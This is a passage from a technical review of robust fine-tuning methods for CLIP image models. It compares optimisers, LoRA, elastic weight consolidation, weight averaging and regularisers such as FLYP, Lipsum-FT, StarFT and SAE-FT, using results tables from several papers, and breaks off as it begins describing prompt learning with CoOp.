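Suppose one layer has steady gradients of 1 and another has steady gradients of 0.01. SGD moves the first layer's weights a hundred times as far as the second's, while AdamW moves both by about the learning rate, η, per step. With SGD, a learning rate low enough to avoid changing the first layer too much may hardly train the second.

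Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, found this kind of imbalance in Vision Transformers, where the gradients of the first layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, were much larger than those of the other layers. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets with distribution shifts, including satellite images, tumour slides and the Waterbirds test. For each optimiser they tried six learning rates and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out reference images. The table gives their averages for a CLIP ViT-B/16.

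| Optimiser | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| AdamW | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| SGD without momentum, first layer frozen | 92.2% | 76.9% |

(Momentum means that SGD follows a running average of recent gradients. The first row uses it too.)

The first layer holds less than 1% of the parameters, yet freezing it removed almost the whole gap between SGD and AdamW. Across all seven models, freezing it raised accuracy under distribution shift from 72.0% to 76.7% with SGD, but only from 76.0% to 76.5% with AdamW. This is good evidence that AdamW's advantage came mostly from not changing the first layer too much.

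The cause seems to lie in pretraining. Kumar and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet design once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the version pretrained with AdamW had unusually large first-layer gradients, and fine-tuning it with SGD gave worse accuracy on shifted images. Older ResNets that Google had pretrained with SGD did equally well when fine-tuned with either optimiser.

This mismatch probably explains part of the ImageNet-RIB result, but it doesn't easily explain why the models differ so much. Kumar and colleagues found that AdamW also tended to do better for Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, yet the ImageNet-21K model in ImageNet-RIB lost only 5.5 points. Something about the web-trained models must make them more sensitive to a harsh fine-tuning recipe.

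The size of the collapse therefore depends mostly on the training recipe. Changing only the recipe cut the LAION-2B model's loss from 38 points to about 5. The ranking is better evidence about the models, since the web-trained ones came last under both recipes, though the experiment doesn't isolate which of their differences is responsible.

### Overfitting, image style, dataset size and a single layer

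Overfitting may contribute to the loss, but having too many parameters for too few images isn't enough to cause it. A ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, yet the ImageNet-trained models, which have the same architecture, were fine-tuned on the same small datasets without collapsing. The LAION-2B model also lost much less when fine-tuned on those datasets with AdamW.

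Accuracy can collapse without a large difference in style, though a model fine-tuned on sketches may also become specialised to them. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs labelled by make and model. Its accuracy on ImageNet, which also consists of photographs, fell from 66.6% to 6.8%.

However, neither the Cars result nor the ImageNet-RIB result can be treated as a measure of robustness to new styles or cameras alone. Most ImageNet classes are not cars, so the drop after fine-tuning on Cars is largely a loss on classes missing from the fine-tuning data. Part of the loss within ImageNet-RIB may have the same cause, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 classes each, while ImageNetV2 covers all 1,000.

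The effect of the fine-tuning set's size is harder to judge. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on all of ImageNet lost only 4.3 points on the five shifts. That is far less than the losses in ImageNet-RIB, but the training recipes also differed. The 4.8-point loss with AdamW shows that a model can train on small datasets without collapsing.

Small datasets also give a model fewer updates in which to change. With batches of 64 images, one pass over ImageNet-A takes about 117 updates, compared with 20,000 for ImageNet. If a model loses most of its accuracy in relatively few updates, the updates may have been too large. A small dataset makes this worse because it has few examples that could correct the damage to other abilities.

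Hwang and colleagues also tried to trace the collapse to changes in a single layer. Freezing that layer made the result worse, with an mRI of −50.1. The layer's changes may have been a symptom of the collapse, or the remaining layers may have changed more to make up for the frozen one. Freezing a layer helped in the optimiser study by Kumar and colleagues but did harm here, so it isn't a dependable fix.

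### Linear probes and low-rank updates

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so any harm is limited to the new class vectors. LoRA changes the encoder's behavior but trains very few parameters. Even so, on ImageNet-RIB it lowered the average accuracy of the LAION-2B model with a zero-shot head by 52.5 points, from 53.5% to about 1%.

The number of trained parameters doesn't limit the damage. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

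$$W'=W+sBA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two thin matrices it trains and s is a scale factor. The low rank restricts how many directions the update can affect, but not how strongly it affects them. One can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W=\sum_k\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, with the strongest first. An update of rank one can subtract $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$ and erase the strongest piece completely. In a 768 by 768 matrix, this takes 1,536 trainable numbers. If later layers depend on that piece, every image gets a damaged embedding.

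Li and colleagues had found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on unseen styles with a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The two results are compatible because the base models and training settings differ. Together they suggest that LoRA needs the same checks as full fine-tuning, and that training few parameters is weak evidence that the old abilities will survive.

### Elastic weight consolidation

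Researchers in continual learning, which studies how a network can learn one task after another, call the loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) argues that it happens because training on a new task changes weights that were important for an old one. The paper's remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes those weights harder to change.

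EWC adds a regulariser to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the weights before fine-tuning and λ sets the overall strength. $F_i$, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much weight i matters:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x;\theta_0)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

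The average runs over images x from the old task, with labels y drawn from the model's own predictions. A weight has a large $F_i$ if a small change in it strongly affects those predictions.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If $D_1$ is the old data and $D_2$ the new, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)=\log p(D_2\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_1)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the new loss. The second contains everything the old data implies about the weights, but is impractical to compute exactly. EWC approximates it using a normal distribution centred on $\theta_0$, whose logarithm is a quadratic penalty.

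Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task's loss is $\frac12(\theta_1-1)^2+\frac12(\theta_2-1)^2$, which is lowest when both equal 1. Let $F_1=9$, $F_2=0.25$ and $\lambda=1$. With the penalty, the best value of each weight is $1/(1+F_i)$, so the important weight moves only to 0.1 and the unimportant one to 0.8. If both weights had the same penalty strength, the average of about 4.6, both would move to about 0.18.

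| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | New-task loss | Estimated damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Equal penalty | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.15 |

EWC does better on both counts because it concentrates its changes in the weights that matter least to what the model has already learned. MERGETUNE's distance term penalizes changes to all weights equally, as did the penalty that performed worse than WiSE-FT in the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues.

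The approximation ignores interactions between weights and is accurate only near the starting point. Estimating $F_i$ also requires data that represents the old abilities. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's pretraining set, so users have to substitute other images, and EWC may then fail to protect abilities those images don't exercise. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes EWC as promising but its wider applicability and theoretical basis as unsettled.

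Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC on two sets of altered handwritten digits, in a paper with the same title as the original. Models trained with EWC forgot significantly less than those trained with plain SGD, but learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. Digits are a much easier test than the range of images CLIP handles, so Hwang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-RIB are more relevant. They found that EWC helped preserve robustness, as did learning without forgetting, another continual-learning method, which penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights.

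### Averaging with a collapsed model

WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, can be applied after any of these training runs. On ImageNet, the averaged CLIP models were always at least as accurate as the same weighted average of the two models' accuracies. If that also held for the LAION-2B model with a zero-shot head, α = 0.5 would guarantee only

$$0.5\times53.5+0.5\times16.1=34.8\%$$

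By this estimate, keeping the loss to 5 points or less would require an α of about 0.13 or lower, though the averaged model could do much better than the estimate, or worse. The best explanation for WiSE-FT's success assumes that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, and the weights of a collapsed model have probably changed too much for that. Training more gently is safer than trying to repair such a model afterwards.

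Remedies tested on large datasets may fail on small ones. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, compared several models and robustness methods using few labelled images. No single model was usually the most robust, and some methods that helped with the full training set did not help on some datasets when labels were scarce.

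### More pretraining data on camera-trap images

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* that more pretraining data made fine-tuned models more robust, which seems to be the opposite conclusion about scale.

The main task was iWildCam-WILDS, in which a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. The fine-tuning set has 129,809 images. The reference test uses the same cameras on other days, and the shifted test uses different cameras. The metric is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results across species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

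Ordinary image networks pretrained on 5,000 images from ImageNet or iNaturalist had about the same effective robustness as networks with no pretraining. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set, gave a clear gain, which kept growing with more data.

The subject of the pretraining images had little effect on robustness. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's objects were about as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although the task involves only animals. Using four times as many classes with the same total number of images made no difference. Very coarse labels did reduce robustness, but even five broad classes were better than no pretraining. Computer-generated fractals helped much less than photographs, but 150,000 realistic images from the image generator Stable Diffusion worked about as well as the same number of photographs.

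Ramanujan and colleagues mostly studied pretraining sets of between 5,000 and 1.3 million images, far smaller than LAION-2B. When they fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam, the models fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs therefore neither improved nor visibly reduced effective robustness compared with pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

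Ramanujan and colleagues also measured how well a newly learned skill carries over to new cameras, while ImageNet-RIB measures how much of a model's earlier skill survives training on something else. A large pretraining set could help a new skill carry over and still leave the model with more earlier skill to lose. The iWildCam training set is also much larger than most of the shifted ImageNet datasets.

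More pretraining data doesn't help on every shift, even by the first measure. Ramanujan and colleagues report that pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch show no such difference on FMoW's satellite images, and that on DomainNet it appears only for some pairs of styles. Cohen-Wang et al. (2025), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You*, offer a rule of thumb that may explain some of this variation. Pretraining can help a model extrapolate to kinds of images that the fine-tuning set lacks, but it doesn't correct a bias in that set. If nearly every water bird in the fine-tuning photographs is on water, a pretrained model can still learn to rely on the water. They found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without such a bias could produce a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it.

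## Training objectives that limit what fine-tuning changes

WiSE-FT and model soups leave the training run alone and average weights afterwards. Another option is to change the loss, so that training itself preserves some property of the original model. Most methods of this kind minimise a sum

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda R$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the model labels the training images correctly, R is a regulariser that measures how far the model has drifted from the original, and λ sets the balance between the two.

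The methods differ mainly in how they measure drift. Penalising changes to the weights did worse than weight averaging in the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues. Three newer methods penalise changes in what the model computes: its scores against random text (Lipsum-FT), its use of backgrounds (StarFT) or the features active in its image representations (SAE-FT). FLYP, an older method, has no regulariser and keeps the loss used to pretrain CLIP.

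### Continuing with the contrastive loss

Ordinary fine-tuning drops CLIP's contrastive loss and trains the image encoder and the head with a classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tests a method, FLYP, that keeps the contrastive loss. FLYP puts each training label into a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a small {class}", and uses the result as the image's caption. It then trains both encoders on these image-caption pairs. After training, FLYP builds the classification head from the class names as usual, using the fine-tuned text encoder.

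FLYP has to run and update the text encoder at every training step, but it doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the text encoder only once, to build the head.

The contrastive loss assumes that each caption in a batch matches only one image, which is often false for labelled data. Captions from the web nearly all differ, but with 1,000 classes and batches of 512 images, about 40% of the images share a class with another image in the batch. If two photographs both have the caption "a photo of a husky", the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other photograph. Because the captions are identical, even a perfect model can assign a probability of at most 50% to the one paired with each photograph. When Goyal and colleagues tried correcting for this, accuracy fell.

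FLYP's gain could come from training the text encoder or from a head that reflects similarities between class names. "Finetune Like You Pretrain" tested this by training both encoders with the same prompts and the ordinary classification loss, and the resulting model did worse than FLYP. The contrastive loss itself therefore seems to matter, though the paper calls its benefit poorly understood.

FLYP was 4.2 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on average across seven shifts (the five ImageNet shifts, iWildCam's new cameras and FMoW's satellite images). When Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on six of those shifts in *StarFT*, FLYP's average lead was only about 1.1 points, and most of it came from ImageNet-A. A better-tuned baseline could explain the smaller lead.

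FLYP also beat full fine-tuning when each class had only a few labelled images. A later paper with almost the same title, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), applies the idea to adversarial robustness.

### Scores against random text

Nam and colleagues attribute CLIP's loss of robustness to a weaker link between its image and text encoders, having found that feature distortion did not explain it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the image encoder but leaves the text encoder unchanged.

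They measure the link with a quantity borrowed from energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely combinations of inputs. The energy of an image x and a text t is minus their similarity score, so a well-matched pair has low energy:

$$E_{\theta}(x,t)=-\,g_{\theta}(x)\cdot h(t)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the image encoder with weights θ and h is the frozen text encoder. The energy gap is the average squared change in energy since before fine-tuning:

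$$\text{gap}(\theta,\theta_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(E_{\theta}(x,t)-E_{\theta_0}(x,t))^2\big]$$

Nam and colleagues used 10,000 random sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) from CLIP's vocabulary as the texts. Across several existing fine-tuning methods, models with a smaller gap kept a larger share of their reference accuracy on shifted images.

This correlation is weak evidence that the link to text is what matters for robustness. Many other measures of closeness to the original model would probably correlate with robustness too, because most of the methods compared pull the model back towards the original.

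Lipsum-FT, named after the filler text that printers use, reduces the gap directly. At each training step it draws M = 80 random texts and adds this regulariser to the classification loss:

$$R=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(g_{\theta}(x)\cdot h(t_m)-g_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot h(t_m)\big)^2$$

The texts do not need to be meaningful, because the regulariser only compares the two models' scores for the same text and does not measure whether that text fits the image.

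A little algebra makes clear what Lipsum-FT allows to change. Write Δr for the change in an image's representation, and $h_m$ for the embedding of text $t_m$. Then

$$R=\tfrac12\,\Delta r^{\top}C\,\Delta r,\qquad C=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_m h_m^{\top}$$

C makes the penalty larger for changes in directions where text embeddings are large. If C were the identity matrix, the penalty would depend only on the squared length of Δr. Suppose representations have two entries and the texts have embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). C is then diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01. Moving an image by 0.3 along the first axis adds a penalty of 0.045, and the same move along the second adds a hundredth of that. The image encoder can therefore adapt to the task along the second axis with little effect on its scores for either text.

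A ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet was more accurate on every test set with Lipsum-FT than with full fine-tuning, by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 10.7 on ImageNet-A. Training took 211 minutes instead of 175, because each image also passes through a frozen copy of the original encoder.

Lipsum-FT differs from an earlier method, context-aware robust fine-tuning (CAR-FT), in two ways, and either change alone brings most of the gain on ImageNet-A. CAR-FT compares the two models' probabilities over a fixed list of contexts and scored 43.7%. Nam and colleagues got 49.2% by comparing raw scores instead of probabilities, 48.4% by switching to random text, and 49.9% by making both changes, which turns CAR-FT into Lipsum-FT.

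A test with bird species supports the energy-gap argument more directly. If fine-tuning leaves the link between images and text intact, class names not used in training should work about as well as before. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 150 species and tested it on all 200, using a frozen zero-shot head. Accuracy on the 50 species missing from training fell from 52.5% to 33.6% with full fine-tuning, but only to 48.5% with Lipsum-FT. On the 150 trained species, the two methods were within a point of each other.

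### Backgrounds and textures

A model fine-tuned on ImageNet can learn to associate a class with its usual background, such as huskies with snow. Kim and colleagues found signs of this after fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP. They tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Accuracy rose slightly for birds on their usual background and fell by 4 to 5 points for birds on the wrong one.

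StarFT keeps FLYP's contrastive loss and adds a regulariser built from misleading captions. To create these captions, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-3.5, what an image classifier might wrongly rely on. The model generated general concepts such as background, texture and resolution, then specific phrases such as "in the mountains". StarFT attaches a random phrase to each caption in the batch, producing captions such as "a photo of a dog in the mountains".

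For image i, let $q_i$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities over these captions, leaving out every caption that names the image's own class. Let $\tilde q_i$ be the original model's probabilities over the same captions. The regulariser is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j \tilde q_{ij}\,\log\frac{\tilde q_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

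Suppose a photograph of a husky on snow is compared with three captions about other things: a cat in the snow, a teapot in the desert and a truck on the beach. The original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. If fine-tuning has strengthened the model's response to snow, the fine-tuned model might give 90%, 5% and 5%, and the divergence is then about 0.31. The divergence is zero only when both models give the same probabilities.

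Kim and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from the misleading phrases. Every model below is a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the last column is the mean over the ImageNet shifts, excluding ObjectNet.

| Training | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| Regulariser with unaltered captions | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Regulariser with random words added | 82.3% | 63.8% |
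| Regulariser with background phrases added | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| StarFT in full | 82.9% | 64.4% |

(The full version also leaves out captions of the image's own class and gradually weakens the regulariser during training.)

Random words account for 3.2 of the 3.8 points that StarFT gains over FLYP on the shifted images, and background phrases add another 0.4. Most of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the fine-tuned model's scores for text close to the original model's, much as in Lipsum-FT, rather than from naming backgrounds.

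The Waterbirds results fit StarFT's stated purpose better. None of the models had trained on Waterbirds. On the combination of bird and background where each model did worst, accuracy was 25.9% for the original model, 21.5% after FLYP and 40.2% after StarFT. The regulariser alone can't explain why StarFT improved on the original model, because it only pulls the fine-tuned model back towards the original. The comparison with random words covers only ImageNet and its shifts, so it doesn't show whether the improvement on Waterbirds requires background phrases.

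StarFT has to process a second set of captions and run a frozen copy of both encoders. According to the extended version of *StarFT* (2025), ten epochs on ImageNet took about ten hours on eight V100 GPUs.

### Features that were active in the original model

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) wanted to control which visual concepts change during fine-tuning. A CLIP representation has 512 entries but encodes more than 512 concepts, so the entries don't match concepts one to one. Each concept is closer to a direction that involves many entries.

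A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such directions. It turns a representation r into a much longer list s, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds r from that list:

$$s=\text{TopK}(W_e r),\qquad \tilde r=W_d s$$

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. For the ViT-B/16, s has 2,048 entries, called features, and only 16 can be active for any image. Training makes $\tilde r$ as close to r as possible. Because so few can be active at once, features often match recognisable things, such as "ladder" or "red paint".

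Morelli and colleagues trained the autoencoder without labels on the original model's representations of ImageNet's training images, then applied it to fine-tuned models.

| Model | Original features still active | Variance the autoencoder fails to rebuild | Similarity to the original representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 100% | 22% | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19% | 128% | 0.40 |
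| WiSE-FT | 43% | 65% | 0.83 |
| Plain penalty on changes | 67% | 23% | 1.00 |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 25% | 0.99 |

The plain (L2) penalty is $\lambda\|\Delta r\|^2$, which is $\lambda$ times the squared length of the change in each image's representation. The similarity in the last column is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, so the fall to 0.40 means that full fine-tuning did more than rotate or rescale the representations.

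The 19% figure needs caution because the autoencoder no longer describes the fine-tuned model well. The 128% in the third column means that it reconstructs the fine-tuned representations worse than if it gave every image the same average vector. A feature that seems to be missing may therefore survive in another direction. Crabbé and colleagues searched each model for concepts separately and found that a fine-tuned CoCa model had lost only about a fifth of them.

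The estimate of how many features remain also depends on how the percentage is defined. Morelli and colleagues divide the number of features active in both models by the number of active features overall, and read 0.19 as 19% of the original features, or about 3 of 16. If "overall" counts features active in either model, 0.19 means that about 5 of the 16 remain. The methods rank the same under both readings.

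SAE-FT uses the frozen autoencoder as part of the loss. Write $s^0$ and $s$ for an image's features before and after fine-tuning, Δs for the difference, p for the number of features, and let $m_k$ be 1 if feature k was active originally and 0 if it was not. The regulariser is

$$R=\lambda_1\|\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\|^2+\lambda_2\,\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}(1-m_k)\,|s_k|$$

The second term penalises features that were inactive in the original model. Suppose there are four features, two can be active at once, and the original values are (3, 2, 0, 0). Changing them to (1, 5, 0, 0) incurs no penalty, because the same two features are active. Changing them to (3, 0, 0, 2) activates a new feature and incurs a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5, before multiplying by $\lambda_2$. Since exactly K features are active, the model cannot add one without dropping another, so the term also discourages dropping the original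 features.

The autoencoder misses part of every representation. A change confined to that part would leave Δs at zero, but the first term would still penalize all of it.

In one example, the original model misclassified a fire truck as a pickup truck. After SAE-FT, the "ladder" feature contributed more to the prediction and "red paint" contributed less, and the model classified the truck correctly. Storing the representations and training the autoencoder took about 70 minutes, compared with roughly 18 hours for ten epochs of fine-tuning. Each SAE-FT training step then takes about 2% longer than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

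### Results for one model

The table compares the methods on a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The first column names the group that ran each experiment. Only Wortsman and colleagues tested ObjectNet, so the means cover the other four ImageNet shifts and aren't comparable with means over all five.

| Experiments by | Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | Mean of four shifts |
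|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | FLYP | 82.6% | 72.7% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% | 60.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | StarFT | 82.9% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 64.4% |
| Nam and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 82.8% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 48.0% | 39.2% | 57.1% |
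| Nam and colleagues | Plain penalty | 83.1% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 49.9% | 43.4% | 59.6% |
| Nam and colleagues | Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 49.9% | 62.7% |
| Morelli and colleagues | Plain penalty | 82.8% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 64.5% |
| Morelli and colleagues | SAE-FT | 82.9% | 73.9% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 52.6% | 64.6% |
| Wortsman and colleagues | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 64.4% |

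The fine-tuned models are all within two points of each other on ImageNet, so they have nearly the same baseline, and a higher mean on the shifts is mostly higher effective robustness. StarFT, SAE-FT, the plain penalty as Morelli and colleagues used it, and WiSE-FT all score about five points higher than the zero-shot model on the shifts and 13 to 15 points higher on ImageNet.

Morelli and colleagues concede that the plain penalty already recovers most of the robustness and that SAE-FT's gains over it are marginal. Under distribution shift, SAE-FT leads by 0.1 points, no more than the variation between their three training runs. Keeping more of the original features doesn't seem to help much either. WiSE-FT preserves 43% of them and SAE-FT 78%, yet their accuracy under shift differs by 0.2 points. SAE-FT has a clearer advantage over WiSE-FT on ImageNet, where it leads by 1.2 points.

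Lipsum-FT's gains over full fine-tuning are well above the variation between runs. Nam and colleagues ran each method five times, and the standard deviation was at most 0.3 points on any test set. The smallest gain was 0.5 points, on ImageNet, and the smallest gain on a shifted test set was 1.0. Kim and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs for FLYP and StarFT. Judging by the variation in the other two groups' results, the average gains over full fine-tuning on the shifted test sets, 1.5 points for FLYP and 5.3 for StarFT, are too large to be chance. The 0.4 points that background phrases add over random words might be partly chance.

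Comparisons between results from different research groups are much less certain. CAR-FT averages 59.4% on the four shifts in Nam and colleagues' experiments and 62.5% in Kim and colleagues' experiments, a difference larger than most gaps between competing methods. Lipsum-FT's lower score in the table is therefore poor evidence that it is worse than StarFT.

The two groups also report different results for the plain penalty, 59.6% and 64.5%. The lower figure was part of the case for Lipsum-FT. Nam and colleagues argued that keeping the representation fixed in every direction is too restrictive, and that only changes affecting the scores for text do harm. The higher figure suggests that a plain penalty can work without any text.

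Nam and colleagues may have used a weaker penalty, which would explain the slightly higher ImageNet accuracy and much lower accuracy under distribution shift in the table. The energy-gap argument could still be right. If text embeddings have length 1, no score can change by more than the length of Δr, so a strong plain penalty also keeps the energy gap small.

Lipsum-FT beats weight averaging on the shifts in a fair comparison within one group. Nam and colleagues averaged their own fine-tuned model with the original, and a mixture of 80% fine-tuned and 20% original weights scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 61.0% on the shifts, 1.7 points below Lipsum-FT. The two methods can also be combined, and a mixture of 90% Lipsum-FT and 10% original weights scored 83.0% on ImageNet and 63.3% on the shifts. Averaging does not always help this much. In the extended version of *StarFT*, it raised StarFT's mean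 on the shifts by only 0.1 points.

The methods also help with larger and newer models. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning lowered mean accuracy on the four shifts from 72.0% to 65.2%, while StarFT and SAE-FT both raised it to about 76%. Morelli and colleagues also tested a SigLIP 2 B/16, which started at 71.8% on the shifts. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 60.5%, a larger drop than for the CLIP model of the same size, while SAE-FT raised it to 73.0%. WiSE-FT reached 72.8%, but its ImageNet accuracy was half a point lower than SAE-FT's.

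### Choosing the strength of the regulariser

Every regulariser needs a strength λ, and increasing λ usually raises accuracy on the shifted test sets and lowers it on ImageNet. Someone who tunes λ on the shifted test sets will get a better result than a user who has no such images. None of the four papers reports tuning λ this way, but the evidence for how they chose their settings varies.

Goyal and colleagues explain most clearly how they chose their training settings. They used held-out reference images to choose the learning rate, weight regularisation and stopping point, and used the shifted sets only for evaluation. Their method, FLYP, also has no λ to tune.

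Kim and colleagues likewise write that they used the shifted sets only for evaluation and selected models by reference accuracy. But the extended version of *StarFT* reports these results for three strengths:

| λ | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 63.1% |
| 0.5 (used for ImageNet) | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 82.4% | 64.9% |

Selecting on ImageNet accuracy alone would lead to 0.1, the value they used for their other datasets, but here it would have lowered accuracy on the shifts by 1.3 points. The difference on ImageNet is small, and the settings might have ranked differently on held-out training images.

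SAE-FT is similar. Morelli and colleagues chose its penalty strengths by a search meant to balance the penalties, but they don't name the data they used. The choice hardly matters here, since an overall strength of 50 gives 83.2% on ImageNet and 64.3% on the shifts, while the 70 they adopted gives 82.9% and 64.6%.

The design of the autoencoder matters more. Mean accuracy on the shifts fell to 60.7% with 32 active features instead of 16, and to about 62% with a dictionary half or twice the size, all below the plain penalty's 64.5%. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the strengths for these variants, so some of the loss may be avoidable. The version they adopted also had the highest ImageNet accuracy, so a user could have found it without shifted images.

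Nam and colleagues chose Lipsum-FT checkpoints by reference accuracy. They used random eight-token texts, although one-token texts did as well or slightly better on ImageNet. Accuracy on the shifts was about 0.7 points higher with the eight-token texts, so even if they chose that length by looking at shifted images, the choice would explain little of the 5.6-point gain over full fine-tuning.

### Features that are not worth keeping

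All these regularisers are designed to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original. Dual risk minimisation, a fine-tuning method from 2024, is based on the view that some pretrained features should not be kept. CLIP already relies on backgrounds before fine-tuning, so a penalty that preserves all pretrained features also preserves that reliance.

Dual risk minimisation is named after two kinds of expected error, or risk: the average over the training data and the worst case under a shift. In an invented example, 95% of the training photographs of cows show them on grass. A model that relies on the grass is right on 98% of those photographs and 40% of the others, so its average accuracy is 95.1%. A model that relies on the animal's shape is right on 94% of both. Training on average error alone favours the first model, although its worst-case accuracy is 54 points lower. Dual risk minimisation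 uses written descriptions of what defines each class to estimate the worst-case error, and so tries to preserve the features they mention.

The camera-trap task iWildCam is a good test of the objection because zero-shot CLIP is nearly useless on it. Morelli and colleagues compiled the macro F1 scores below. CaRot is a variant of FLYP that trains the model to match a slowly updated copy of itself, starting from the zero-shot model.

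| Method | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 |
| CaRot | 40.6 | 29.2 |
| Plain penalty | 48.1 | 34.7 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 |

CaRot was one of the better methods on ImageNet, with 83.1% there and a mean of 63.7% on the four shifts. Here, both CaRot and WiSE-FT with its default mixture do worse than full fine-tuning on both sets of cameras. The plain penalty no longer improves on full fine-tuning for new cameras. Kim and colleagues attribute CaRot's failure to copying a model that was poor to begin with.

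StarFT avoids some of this by leaving out captions of the image's own class, for which the original model's confidence is least useful. Without that step, its score on new cameras falls from 37.1 to 35.0. SAE-FT restricts which features are active but lets training change their strength freely, which may be why it beats the plain penalty by 3.4 points. The evidence for that advantage is modest because SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between runs.

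Staying close to the original model can help even when that model is weak. Zero-shot CLIP also performs poorly on FMoW's satellite images, with 18.7% accuracy in the worst region, yet both the plain penalty and SAE-FT reached 42.8% there, compared with 40.2% for full fine-tuning. Evidently, CLIP's representations can contain features that are useful for a task even when its class names don't pick them out.

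## Learned prompts and classes missing from the training data

Prompt learning leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trains only the words around the class name. It can lower accuracy by more than ten points on classes that were missing from the training data, even though it looks like the safest way to adapt a model.

### CoOp and CoCoOp

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, wanted to replace the trial and error of writing prompts. On one dataset, adding the word "a" before the class name had raised CLIP's accuracy by more than five points. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), learns M prompt vectors instead. The text encoder h then receives

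$$t_c=[v_1,\dots,v_M,e_c]$$

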